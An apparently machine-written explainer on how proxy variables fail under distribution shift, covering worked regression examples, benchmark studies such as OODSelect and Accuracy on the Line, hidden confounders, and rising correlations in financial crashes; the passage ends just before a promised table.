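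Across all 60 test environments, the model with the proxy had an average MSE of 2.29, compared with 3.38 for the model without it, but these averages depend on the mix of shifts. In the 20 environments with extra noise in X, the formula gives an MSE of 2.78 with the proxy and 2.44 without it. Because a proxy can reduce average error but increase error in one kind of environment, Zuo and Wang developed an algorithm that selects the inputs for each environment separately.

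### Changes in the causes

The table uses the simple example again, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 from training without shifts. It shows how different changes affect the two models and the correlation between the proxy and the target.

| Change after training | MSE with C2 alone | MSE with C2 and X | Correlation of X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Mean of C1 rises by 4 | 18 | 5.5 | 0 |
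| Noise of variance 16 in C2 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.84 |
| Noise of variance 16 in X | 2 | 5.5 | 0 |
| X no longer depends on C1 | 2 | 2.25 | −0.41 |
| X depends on C1 with the opposite sign | 2 | 3.5 | −0.67 |

The mean of C1 would rise if the ward started admitting patients with worse kidneys. If it rises by m, the model without creatinine misses the whole change, and its MSE becomes 2 + m². Creatinine also rises by m, so the model that uses it raises its predictions by m/2, and its MSE becomes 1.5 + m²/4. The proxy's advantage therefore grows from 0.5 to 0.5 + ¾m².

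Noise in C2 means that patients differ more in how much muscle they have lost. It changes neither model's error, because the extra variation in C2 shifts Y and both models' predictions by the same amount, and it still cancels in the sum X + C2. Errors in recording C2, however, would increase both models' errors. The model with the proxy gives C2 a weight of 1.5, so recording errors of variance v would add 2.25v to its MSE but only v to the other model's. The proxy would then become harmful at v = 0.4, even though X itself is intact.

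The correlation between X and Y is a poor guide to how much error a broken proxy causes. Noise in C2 changes the correlation from 0 to −0.84 without adding any error, while noise in X more than triples the error and leaves the correlation at 0. The error depends on the relation between X and the part of Y that the other inputs don't explain.

### Choosing a weight for the worst case

If the noise in X could be arbitrarily large, the only safe choice in this example would be to drop the proxy. But if the possible changes are limited, a predictor based on causes may not have the lowest worst-case error (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020, *A causal framework for distribution generalization*).

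Suppose the variance of the noise added to X never exceeds 2. In the worst case, the model without X and the model with a weight of ½ both have an MSE of 2. The predictor C2 + ¼(X + C2) has an MSE of 1.625 while the proxy is intact and at most 1.75 if it breaks. If the limit on the variance is 16 instead, the best weight for the worst case is 1/18, which leaves almost none of the proxy's benefit. The choice of weight therefore depends on how badly the proxy might break, and the training data may contain no information about that.

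### When the proxy reverses

The link between the proxy and the hidden cause can also weaken or change sign. If X = kC1 − C2 + ε_X, where k was 1 in training, the MSE with the proxy is

(1 − k/2)² + 1.25

The proxy becomes harmful only when k falls below about 0.27, after the link has lost more than 70% of its strength. With no link at all, the MSE is 2.25, slightly worse than the MSE of 2 without the proxy. A full reversal, k = −1, raises the MSE to 3.5. The reversed proxy carries as much information as before, so refitting the model with a weight of −0.5 on X would return the MSE to 1.5.

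Using the proxy lowers the MSE by 0.5 while the proxy is intact and raises it by 1.5 after the reversal. The increase is three times the reduction for any linear model fitted by least squares, provided that the reversal changes only the sign of the proxy's relation to the part of the target that the other inputs leave unexplained. Using such a proxy therefore lowers the MSE on average if the proxy is reversed less than a quarter of the time.

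Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, simulated a reversal with these equations:

Y = 2U + Z + ε

X_causal = U + η

X_spur = sZ + ξ

U and Z are independent with variance 1, and ε, η and ξ are noise. Switching the sign s from +1 in training to −1 in the test does not change the distribution of the inputs. The ERM model used X_causal and X_spur, and its test error was about 18 times its training error at every sample size.

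The test error is 18 times the training error in large part because the training error is small. The reversal adds 4b to the MSE, where b is the model's weight on X_spur. Since b cannot exceed 1, a factor of 18 requires a training error below about 0.24. Fokoué does not state the noise variances, but if all of them were 1, the same reversal would raise the MSE from 3.5 to 5.5, a factor of 1.6.

Fokoué compares the ERM model with a predictor whose test error was only 1.06 times its training error, but that predictor received Z as an input, which is impossible if Z is hidden. A more realistic alternative is to drop X_spur. Given the factor of 18, the equations imply that a model without X_spur would have an MSE between 1.0 and 1.2 in both environments. The model with X_spur has an MSE of about 0.2 in training and between 3.4 and 4.2 after the reversal. Dropping X_spur would avoid this increase,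 but the error in the training environment would be about five times as high.

### Why more data does not help

More examples from the training environment would only make the estimate of the old weight more precise. In the hidden-cause example, imprecise weights add about 0.05 to the MSE of 1.5 with 100 examples and almost nothing with 10,000. The weight on X converges to 0.5, so noise of variance 16 still adds 4 to the MSE.

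Fokoué states in a theorem that, with more data from one environment, ERM converges to the predictor with the lowest error in that environment, which may not be the one with the lowest worst-case error across environments. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that even the best predictor for an entire population can be nearly perfect on that population and fail on another. Sampling error does not cause such a failure. The proof does not show how common these cases are.

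In Zuo and Wang's results, increasing the data from 5 to 100 observations per training environment lowered the average test MSE of the model with the proxy only from 2.32 to 2.29. Training on environments with different shifts made a larger difference, since the MSE was 2.42 when none of the training environments had a shift.

In Fokoué's simulation, training on equal amounts of data from both environments would work like exact reweighting and bring the weight on X_spur to zero. But to collect that data, researchers must know of an environment where the proxy is reversed or happen to sample one.

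Fokoué's theorem also guarantees that a predictor built on causally invariant features has the lowest possible error in every environment. The guarantee does not cover the C2-only model in the hidden-cause example, because C2 is a cause but not an invariant feature when the mean of C1 changes.

### What the linear example leaves out

In a linear model, the proxy has the same weight for every patient, so noise in the proxy adds the same expected error to every prediction. With an interaction, the weight depends on another input. Suppose a model contains the term 0.5·X·W, where X is the proxy and W is the patient's age in some standard unit. Noise of variance d² in X then adds 0.25·W²·d² to the expected squared error, which is nine times as much for a patient with W = 3 as for one with W = 1. The average error can look acceptable while one group of patients gets very poor predictions. If the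 model is used on a ward with older patients, the expected error also grows, even if the noise in the proxy stays the same.

A change in the proxy alters a classifier's prediction only if it moves the score across the boundary between two classes. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) analyses a linear classifier with a proxy that is either +1 or −1. As the proxy's agreement with the label approaches 100% in training, the proxy's weight grows to about 1. The margin, or how far the score lies on the correct side of the boundary, is also about 1. Flipping the proxy then lowers the margin by about 2, so the prediction becomes wrong. With a weight of 0.4, the same flip would lower a margin of 1 to 0.2, and the prediction would still be correct.

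A small difference in a proxy's reliability during training can cause a large difference in error after the proxy breaks. Suppose a classifier has two independent yes-or-no clues, a proxy and a true feature that is right 85% of the time. The best rule is to follow whichever clue is more reliable. If the proxy is right 84% of the time in training, the classifier follows the true feature, and its accuracy stays at 85% when the proxy reverses. If the proxy is right 86% of the time, the classifier follows the proxy, and its accuracy drops to 14% after the reversal.

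Fokoué ran a related simulation in which shape determined the label and colour was the proxy. When colour agreed with the label 98% of the time in training, ERM's accuracy was close to 99% in training but 14% after that correlation was reversed. A model that used only shape stayed near 85% in both cases.

The linear example also assumes that the relation between inputs and target continues in a straight line. A broken proxy can easily push inputs outside the range of the training data, where models with similar predictions on familiar data may differ widely. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, fitted several models to data from a cubic curve between −2 and 2. Outside that range, the linear model continued its line. The model built from decision trees, which split the data into ranges and predict one value for each, gave a constant prediction. The neural network fitted the training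 data almost perfectly, but its predictions outside the range were arbitrary.

In one example, Y = X³ and the training inputs are spread evenly between −2 and 2. At X = 4 the true value is 64. The best straight line predicts 9.6, while trees predict at most about 8, the largest value in the training data. A model that extended the curve's slope at X = 2 would predict 32. The trees have the largest error here, but not extrapolating helps when the input itself is wrong. In the earlier example of a switch to μmol/l, trees would treat a reading of 100 like the highest creatinine level in the training data, so they would not add 200 days to the forecast.

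How neural networks behave outside the training range depends on their design. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of a simple network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, quickly become linear in any direction away from the origin. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) examines a network of GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU. The network's predictions diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side.

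*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports instead that as inputs move away from the training data, the predictions of deep networks often approach a constant, close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing any input. This would limit the error from an extreme reading, which would keep growing in a network that continues linearly. The theorem about ReLU networks covers a simple design and the finding about deep networks is only a tendency, so developers would have to test a particular network on extreme inputs to learn how it behaves.

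Training data cannot establish how much error a broken proxy will cause without further assumptions. Christiansen and colleagues prove that guarantees for inputs beyond the training range require strong assumptions about the function that links inputs to the target. Their method assumes that the function continues in a straight line beyond that range.

Shen and Meinshausen instead assume that noise η is added to the input before the curve g is applied, so that Y = g(X + η). Some outcomes near the edge of the data then reflect values of g beyond it, and if g only rises or only falls, they can be used to infer how the curve continues. This helps when an intact proxy is unusually high, but if creatinine is high because of trimethoprim, even a perfectly extended curve gives the wrong prediction.

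## How often proxy failures appear in tests

Researchers study how often proxies break in practice with benchmarks that test models on data from a new hospital, camera or year. On most of these benchmarks, the models that do best on data like their training data also do best on the new data, which suggests that what they learn carries over. But the same models can do worst on large parts of the new data, and researchers disagree about what that means.

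### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They tested each model on held-out data from its training source and on shifted data, then plotted the two accuracies against each other. After they rescaled both axes to stretch differences near 0% and 100%, the points for most pairs of datasets lay close to a rising straight line.

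The fit was often very close, as measured by R², the share of the variation in one accuracy that the line accounts for. R² was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested on a rebuilt version of that set. It was 0.984 for satellite images from later years. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, it was 0.881 among pretrained models but only 0.536 among models trained from scratch. In experiments on several of the datasets, changing a model's settings, training time or amount of data moved the model along the line.

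*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that many researchers take this pattern as evidence that harmful proxies are uncommon. If a proxy helps in training and hurts elsewhere, models that rely on it more should do better on familiar data and worse on new data, so the line would slope downwards.

A rising line between models' accuracy on the original and shifted test sets is weaker evidence against proxy failure than it seems, because it shows how models rank, not how much accuracy they lose. Miller and colleagues note that accuracy on rebuilt test sets can fall substantially even when the line fits almost perfectly. If all models rely on the same proxy to a similar degree, they all lose accuracy when it breaks, and their ranking stays the same.

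The correlation also depends on how much the models differ in quality, just as the correlation between creatinine and length of stay depended on the mix of patients. Including some very poor models can produce a high correlation even if the good models differ unpredictably. On Camelyon17, the collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on a new one. The variation remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs. Salaudeen and colleagues report correlations of 0.99 and 0.80 for two held-out hospitals in the same collection. Their models may have varied more in quality, which could explain the difference, but a hospital choosing a model would compare only the good ones.

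### How OODSelect picks its subsets

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a rising line can hide parts of the new data where the relation is reversed. Their method, OODSelect, searches for such subsets. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning data from a different distribution than the training data.)

The researchers first train between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and record which new examples each model classifies correctly. They then look for S examples on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their accuracy on familiar data. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the method gives each example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent:

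minimise corr(a, a_s) + λ(S − Σ_j s_j)²

Here a is the list of the models' accuracies on familiar data, and a_s is the list of their accuracies on the weighted new examples, both rescaled as in the earlier study. The second term is a penalty of strength λ that keeps the total weight close to S.

For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. The last column gives the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models and is therefore less sensitive to a few unusual ones.

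| New data | Examples | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
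| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches of objects) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues say that their conclusions hold under rank correlation. That is true for the chest X-rays, but the rank correlation on these subsets is positive for PACS and hospital 5, so a few models may account for the reversal there.

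The chest X-ray models learned to detect any abnormality using images from four collections, and the new images came from a fifth. The correlation was between −0.97 and −0.99 on subsets of 10,000 to 30,000 images, about zero at 60,000, and 0.85 on the full set, so the positive correlation depends on a minority of the images.

Images without an abnormality made up almost the same share of the 55,000-image subset (39%) as of the full set (38%), so a change in that share does not explain the reversal. A category of conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, was more common in the subset (68%) than in the full set (61%). Salaudeen and colleagues report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the area around the heart. These findings do not identify which proxy the models used. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s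 critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, gives the hypothetical example of a model that links a disease to an irrelevant marking on one hospital's X-rays and misses the disease at a hospital that does not use the marking.

### Could the search create the result?

A search through thousands of examples for a subset with a negative correlation could find one by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets using 60% of the models, tuned the search on another 20% and reported correlations for the remaining 20%. If the models' errors were unrelated, a subset chosen with one group of models would not show a negative correlation in another.

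Similar models may still share incidental design features, so in a further test on the chest X-rays, the researchers used different families of neural network to choose the subset and to measure the correlation. The strength of the correlation changed, but the conclusion held.

The researchers also compared OODSelect with simpler ways of choosing examples. Random subsets generally kept the positive correlation. The examples that most models got wrong usually gave correlations near zero, although on the chest X-rays it reached −0.44 at 7,500 images, compared with −0.98 for OODSelect. Choosing the images that looked least like the training images often gave positive correlations. OODSelect's subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random ones would, even though the researchers had selected each one separately.

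These checks make chance an unlikely explanation, but wrong labels could also produce a reversal that carries over to new models. In a yes-or-no task, a better model is more likely to give the true answer, which counts as an error if the label is wrong. The comparison with the hardest examples does not clearly rule this out, because those examples would include any mislabelled images. Running the same search on held-out familiar data would show how large a reversed subset can be without any distribution shift.

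The size of a subset is also easy to misread. Suppose that three models, A, B and C, are tested on 1,000 new patients, and that C is the most accurate on familiar data and A the least. All three are right about 700 of the patients. On another 200, their accuracies are 60%, 75% and 90%. On the last 100, the order is reversed, at 70%, 60% and 50%. Overall accuracy is 89%, 91% and 93%, the same ranking as on familiar data. But without the group of 200, accuracy is 96.25%, 95% and 93.75%. The correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data is then close to −1 for 80% of the patients, even though the models differ on only 100 of those 800.

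OODSelect can likewise fill its subsets with examples that all models classify alike. Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". This refers to average accuracy over a subset, and the model is not necessarily worse for every patient in it. The evidence supports the more cautious wording in Salaudeen and colleagues' published abstract, that the positive correlation "can be" a result of averaging over different kinds of examples, rather than the preprint's "is often".

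### Causes only, or all inputs

Another way to look for harmful proxies is to remove them and see whether the model does better on new data. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) did this for 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, it compared models trained on three sets of inputs: those that almost certainly influence the target, those that plausibly do, and all of them.

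For predicting diabetes, for example, the strict set contained education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The wider set added inputs such as obesity, diet and exercise, which may influence diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. The full set also included effects of diabetes, such as high blood pressure.

In all 16 tasks, the models that used all inputs were the most accurate on both familiar and new data. They also lost less accuracy going from familiar to new data than models that used the strict set, although some of these differences were within the margin of error. Adding known effects of the target to the strict set improved accuracy on new data. Methods designed to find invariant predictors did no better than ordinary training on the causal inputs. The findings held when Nastl and Hardt moved single inputs between the sets.

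The comparison changes the amount of information as well as its type. For predicting death in hospital, the strict set has five inputs, the wider set 1,445 and the full set 7,491. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that the strict set may leave out real causes. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, give average accuracies on new environments for some of the same tasks, which show where most of the gain comes from:

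| Training method | Strict set | Wider set | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Risk extrapolation (VREx) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

IRM and VREx are methods for learning invariant predictors. For every method except IRM, most or all of the accuracy gain came from adding inputs that may be causes. Adding the remaining inputs slightly lowered accuracy for three of the five methods. These averages come from randomly chosen settings, whereas Nastl and Hardt tuned their models, so small differences mean little. Still, the averages suggest that leaving out possible causes hurts accuracy, while clearly non-causal inputs add little to a model that already includes the possible causes.

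*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used seven image datasets to test algorithms designed to generalize to new environments, and found that carefully implemented empirical risk minimization (ERM) matched the best of them.

### What invariant prediction promises

The argument for invariant predictors is that they have the lowest worst-case error. Suppose the target is Y = f(Z) + ε, where Z contains all direct causes of Y and ε is independent noise. In a new environment the inputs may change in any way, but f and the noise stay the same. The causal predictor, f(Z), then has an MSE of var(ε) in every environment. For any other predictor, some change in the inputs could make the error larger, and in a linear model there is no limit to how much larger.

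Nastl and Hardt explain that this guarantee assumes that the inputs include every direct cause of the target and that the new environment differs only through changes to the inputs. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) likewise describes the approach as one in which the mechanism that produces the target never changes. Under such assumptions, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) proves that invariant training can approach the ideal predictor in some settings where ordinary training remains biased, such as when the inputs contain effects of the target.

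Even when the assumptions hold, the model with the lowest worst-case error may not have the lowest error in a particular new environment. In simulations by Nastl and Hardt, causal inputs gave the best accuracy on new data only after a strong shift. The shifts in their 16 tasks may have been too mild for causal inputs to do best.

People usually label images by looking at them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which introduced IRM, argues that P(Y | X) is often stable across environments in such cases, so ordinary training has a good chance of success. This may be one reason for the rising lines on image benchmarks. The argument does not extend to targets such as whether someone will develop diabetes or die in hospital, because these outcomes do not depend on a person reading the inputs.

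The guarantee fails if a direct cause is missing from the inputs, because no model can then compute f(Z). That is why, in the previous section's linear example, the model without the proxy missed the entire change in the hidden cause.

### Hidden confounders

A confounder is a variable that influences both an input and the target. Reddy and colleagues argue that using all inputs works so well because of hidden confounders. When a hidden confounder changes between environments, it can change the inputs, the target and the relation between them all at once. Other inputs can help if they carry information about the confounder.

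Here is an invented example. Let U be the severity of illness at a hospital, X the dose of a drug and Y a recovery score, all measured relative to a baseline:

X = U + ε_X

Y = X − 2U + ε_Y

The noise terms are independent with variance 1, and the model does not observe U. Within each hospital, one extra unit of the drug improves recovery by one point. But hospitals with sicker patients give higher doses and have worse outcomes. If the training data come equally from three hospitals with severities of 0, 5 and 10, their average recovery scores are 0, −5 and −10. A regression of Y on X across all patients gives a slope of −0.89, as if the drug were harmful. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

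Now apply three models to a fourth hospital with a severity of 20, where the average score is −20:

| Model | Average prediction | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on dose, slope −0.89 | −18.3 | 7.4 |
| Correct causal slope of 1, average intercept | 10 | 901 |
| Dose and the hospital's average dose | −20 | 1 |

The causal slope is correct for choosing a dose, but it predicts badly because severity has changed and is not an input to the model. The misleading slope of −0.89 predicts much better because a high dose is a proxy for severe illness. The third model predicts best because the hospital's average dose reflects severity. Both the first and third models would fail at a hospital that gave high doses to mildly ill patients.

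Reddy and colleagues ran a similar simulation in which ordinary training, IRM, VREx and Group DRO all learned a relation with the wrong sign. Adding summaries of each environment's inputs, such as their mean and spread, recovered the correct sign. Adding a proxy for the confounder improved predictions further.

They also claim to prove that predicting well under such shifts requires learning relations specific to each environment. The preprint's proof assumes that, when X causes Y, X provides at least as much information about the environment when Y is known as when Y is unknown. The drug example violates this assumption. The dose and the recovery score each almost identify the hospital on their own, so the dose adds little once the score is known. Learning environment-specific relations helps in this example, but the proof does not show that it is always necessary.

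The evidence for hidden confounders in the real datasets is indirect. Reddy and colleagues estimated how much P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) differed between environments, and took shifts in all four as a sign of hidden confounding. But a change in how a hospital measures an input could also produce several of these shifts at once. The estimates are also doubtful. The measure of concept shift is the information that the environment adds about the target once the inputs are known, which cannot exceed one bit for a yes-or-no target, yet the reported value for diabetes is 2.13. Reddy and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest hidden confounders. Its suggestions are plausible but do not show that these confounders caused the shifts.

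### Benchmarks that keep the correlations

The other explanation is that the benchmarks don't break the proxy correlations. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that a correlation, such as that between occupation and gender, can hold in both the training and test environments. A model that relies on it then scores well on average in both, even if it fails for people who don't fit the pattern. In a separate theoretical analysis from 2025, Salaudeen and coauthors suggest giving priority to benchmarks that don't show accuracy on the line.

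Benchmarks for language models may have a similar problem. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked question-answering test sets against shortcuts that models are known to use, and found that the sets differed greatly in how well they measured robustness to those shortcuts. A model may therefore score well on one of these sets only because the set did not test the shortcut it uses.

The two explanations can both be true. A proxy for a hidden confounder helps on new data only while its link to the confounder holds, so the confounding explanation also requires some correlations to hold. If hidden confounding is responsible, the relation between the target and its observed causes changes between environments, and the other inputs partly correct for that change. If the benchmarks only preserve the proxies, that relation may be stable, and the other inputs just add information.

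With outcomes from both environments, researchers could fit the relation between the target and the observed causes in each and compare the results. They could also record a suspected confounder. For example, Reddy and colleagues note that US states have different eligibility rules for food stamps. If non-causal inputs help because they reflect these rules, they should help more between states whose rules differ more, and most of their benefit should disappear once the rules are added as inputs. If the benefit remains, the rules are not the explanation, though another hidden confounder might be.

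Testing the models where a non-causal input's relation to the target is known to have changed would show how much the original result depended on the benchmark. If the model with all inputs then did worse than the one with only causal inputs, its earlier advantage would have depended on proxies keeping their correlation with the target. Nastl and Hardt say their findings do not contradict the theory of invariant prediction, but they put the burden on its supporters to provide real datasets where causal methods work better.

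### What average accuracy hides

An average can hide a failure because gains on some examples offset losses on others. In the example with three models, a hospital that chose model C over model A for its overall accuracy would get 60 more correct predictions on one group of patients and 20 fewer on another. C is the better choice if all errors are equally serious, but not if the 100 patients in the smaller group have a disease that is dangerous to miss.

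Averaging accuracy across environments can also change which training method looks best. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) proposed a method that was only competitive with others on average, but had the highest accuracy in the worst environment. Accuracy in the worst environment still does not reveal a failure within that environment, such as the one on the chest X-rays. OODSelect can point to such failures because, unlike group reweighting, it needs no group labels.

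None of these studies gives a general rate of proxy failure. Researchers chose the benchmarks partly because suitable data existed, and OODSelect searches for the largest reversal it can find. A hospital therefore can't use the size of the subsets it finds to estimate how likely its own model is to fail. It would have to test the model on its own patients and examine the errors by group.

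## Why correlations change under stress

The correlation between two variables often changes in a crisis, as investors see when markets crash and hospitals may see in patient data during an epidemic. This change does not necessarily mean that a proxy has broken. As the example of the two hospital wards showed, the correlation also depends on how much the variables vary, and they usually vary more in a crisis.

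### Larger swings with the same slope

Boyer, Gibson and Loretan (1997), in *Pitfalls in Tests for Changes in Correlations*, give a formula for how the correlation changes with the spread of X. Suppose X and Y are normally distributed with correlation r. If someone selects cases by their values of X, and the variance of X among them is k times its usual value, the correlation in the selected cases is

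r_k = r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/k)

For example, let X and Y both have variance 1 and let Y = 0.5X + ε, where the noise ε has variance 0.75. The correlation is 0.5. If the variance of X rises to 4, the covariance rises to 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the variance of Y rises to 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 = 1.75. The correlation is then 2/√(4 × 1.75), or about 0.76. If the variance of X is instead 0.25, the correlation is about 0.28.

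The slope is 0.5 in all three cases, and a model that uses it has an MSE of 0.75 each time, so the regression still holds. X accounts for a larger share of the variation in Y when X itself varies more.

Common ways of splitting data also change the correlation. Boyer and colleagues calculate that when the true correlation is 0.5, it is 0.77 among the 10% of cases with the most extreme values of X and 0.42 among the rest. Sorting the cases by X and dividing them into tenths gives a correlation of 0.23 within each of the two outermost tenths and only 0.04 within each of the middle ones.

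Actual exchange rates showed much the same pattern. Between 1991 and 1998, the daily changes of the German mark and the Japanese yen against the dollar had a correlation of 0.50. The correlation was 0.73 on the 10% of days when the mark moved most and 0.39 on the other days. Both figures are within the range that Boyer and colleagues would expect if the true correlation never changed.

Selecting cases by their Y values also changes the slope. Suppose a hospital studies only its most extreme outcomes, and the variance of Y among them is four times normal. In the example above, the fitted slope of Y on X would be 1.14 instead of 0.5, even though the relation in the full data has not changed. A review that starts from the cases with the worst outcomes can therefore make a working proxy look broken.

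Boyer and colleagues cite other evidence that correlations do change. They recommend starting with a model that allows correlations to differ between calm and turbulent periods, fitting it, and then testing whether the estimated correlations differ. They add that choosing the model because it is already known to fit the data can reintroduce the selection problem.

### Hong Kong in 1997

Economists had often taken a rise in correlation after a crash as evidence of contagion, meaning that the links between markets had become stronger. Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, recalculated such correlations with an equivalent formula. Their derivation does not require a normal distribution, but it does require that the noise in Y has a constant variance and is uncorrelated with X. Solving the formula for r gives the correlation adjusted for the larger variance:

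r = r_k / √(1 + (k − 1)(1 − r_k²))

With k = 4, a measured correlation of 0.76 becomes 0.5 again.

Forbes and Rigobon's main test compared Hong Kong's share market with 27 others during the month from 17 October 1997, when Hong Kong crashed. Without an adjustment for higher volatility, the average correlation with Hong Kong was 0.20 from the start of 1996 until the crash and 0.53 in that month, and the increase was significant for 15 markets. With the adjustment, the average rose from 0.22 to 0.32, and only Italy's increase was significant. They found a similar pattern for the crash of 1987 and the fall of the Mexican peso in 1994.

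"No contagion" is a stronger conclusion than this test supports, because a single month of data gives imprecise estimates. For example, the adjusted correlation between Hong Kong and France rose from 0.25 to 0.60, but the increase was not statistically significant.

The result also depends on where the extra variance came from. In *Some Contagion, Some Interdependence*, Corsetti, Pericoli and Sbracia used a more general test and found contagion in 5 of 17 countries after the same crash, given plausible values for the variance of Hong Kong-specific shocks. Forbes and Rigobon acknowledge that their adjustment would have to change if unobserved shocks hit several markets at once, though preliminary work suggested that this had little effect on their results.

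### A shared factor

A shock that affects several variables at once can raise their correlation by more than the formula predicts. Suppose two measurements share a factor F and each also has its own independent variation:

X₁ = F + U₁

X₂ = F + U₂

In a hospital, F could be the effect of excess fluid, which dilutes the blood and can lower several readings together. If F has variance 1 and U₁ and U₂ each have variance 4, the correlation between the measurements is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If the standard deviation of F doubles, its variance becomes 4 and the correlation rises to 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5.

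The variance of each measurement rises from 5 to 8, so k = 1.6. If the slope of X₂ on X₁ stayed constant, this would raise the correlation only from 0.2 to 0.25. The correlation rises to 0.5 because the slope also increases from 0.2 to 0.5.

The MSE of a model that predicts X₂ from X₁ therefore rises from 4.8 to 6.72, and refitting would lower it to 6. But each measurement still responds to F in the same way, so a model that also observed F would not need refitting, just as a model with the prescription record can account for trimethoprim.

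World share markets have a strong common factor. Sandoval and Franca (2011), in *Correlation of financial markets in times of crisis*, analysed 23 share indices from 1987, the year of the Black Monday crash. A common factor, in which nearly all the indices moved in the same direction, accounted for about 28% of their variation, more than three times the largest share expected from random data. In 1987, 1998, 2001 and 2008, the average correlation between markets was high when this factor was volatile.

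That last finding is partly arithmetic. The common component is close to an average of the indices, and an average varies more when its parts move together. To find out whether the links between markets changed, researchers have to estimate how strongly each market responds to a given shock. In *International Equity Markets Interdependence*, Bua and Trecroci (2018) do this for share indices, using common and country-specific shocks. Forced selling by funds with similar holdings can also act as a shared factor.

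### Ten proxies with the same error

Averaging several proxies is a standard way to reduce error, and it works because independent errors partly cancel out. Suppose a model averages ten proxies for the same quantity, each with an error of variance 1. If every pair of errors has correlation c, the variance of the average error is

(1 + 9c) / 10

If ten proxies each have an error variance of 1, their average has an error variance of 0.1 when the errors are independent. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 0.19, about the same as for five independent proxies. At a correlation of 0.8 it is 0.82, hardly better than a single proxy, and averaging a hundred proxies would only reduce it to 0.80.

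No single proxy has become less accurate in this example, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem. Comparing them with each other would be misleading, because they agree more closely as their average becomes less accurate. The variance of the ten readings around their average falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Similarly, a hospital that treated agreement between ten blood tests as a sign of certainty would be most confident when dilution had distorted all of them.

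In practice the error can grow even more. The calculation above keeps each proxy's total error variance at 1, so the shared part can grow only if the independent part shrinks. If stress instead adds shared error and leaves the independent variance at 0.9, the shared variance must reach 3.6 to produce a correlation of 0.8. The variance of the average error is then 3.69, about 19 times its original value, while the spread between the proxies does not change.

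Refitting recovers only part of the loss. Suppose the target is the quantity behind the proxies and has variance 1, and each proxy's error also has variance 1 and is unrelated to the target. In normal times, when the errors have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the best linear model multiplies the average of the proxies by 0.84 and has an MSE of 0.16. If the correlation rises to 0.8 and the variances stay the same, that model's MSE rises to 0.60, and refitting lowers it to 0.45. About two thirds of the increase therefore comes from lost information. In the earlier example of a noisy creatinine test, most of the added error came from the outdated weight.

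The same formula applies to a group of models whose predictions are averaged. If they all learned to use the same proxy, their errors become correlated when the proxy stops tracking the target, and averaging does little to reduce the error.

### Share prices in severe falls

Investors who spread their money across countries or companies rely on the same kind of averaging. To find out whether this averaging fails in a crash, researchers have to separate a real rise in correlation from the effect of selecting extreme cases.

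In *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, Longin and Solnik (2000) studied monthly stock returns in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan from 1959 to 1996. They estimated the correlation between large moves in the same direction, such as months in which both markets fell by more than 5%. Selecting on both variables in this way lowers the correlation. If two normally distributed variables have a correlation of 0.8, it drops to 0.48 among cases where both are more than one standard deviation above average, and to 0.14 where both are more than four above.

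The table shows the results for the United States and Britain, whose overall correlation was 0.52. The last column shows what a normal distribution would produce for moves in either direction.

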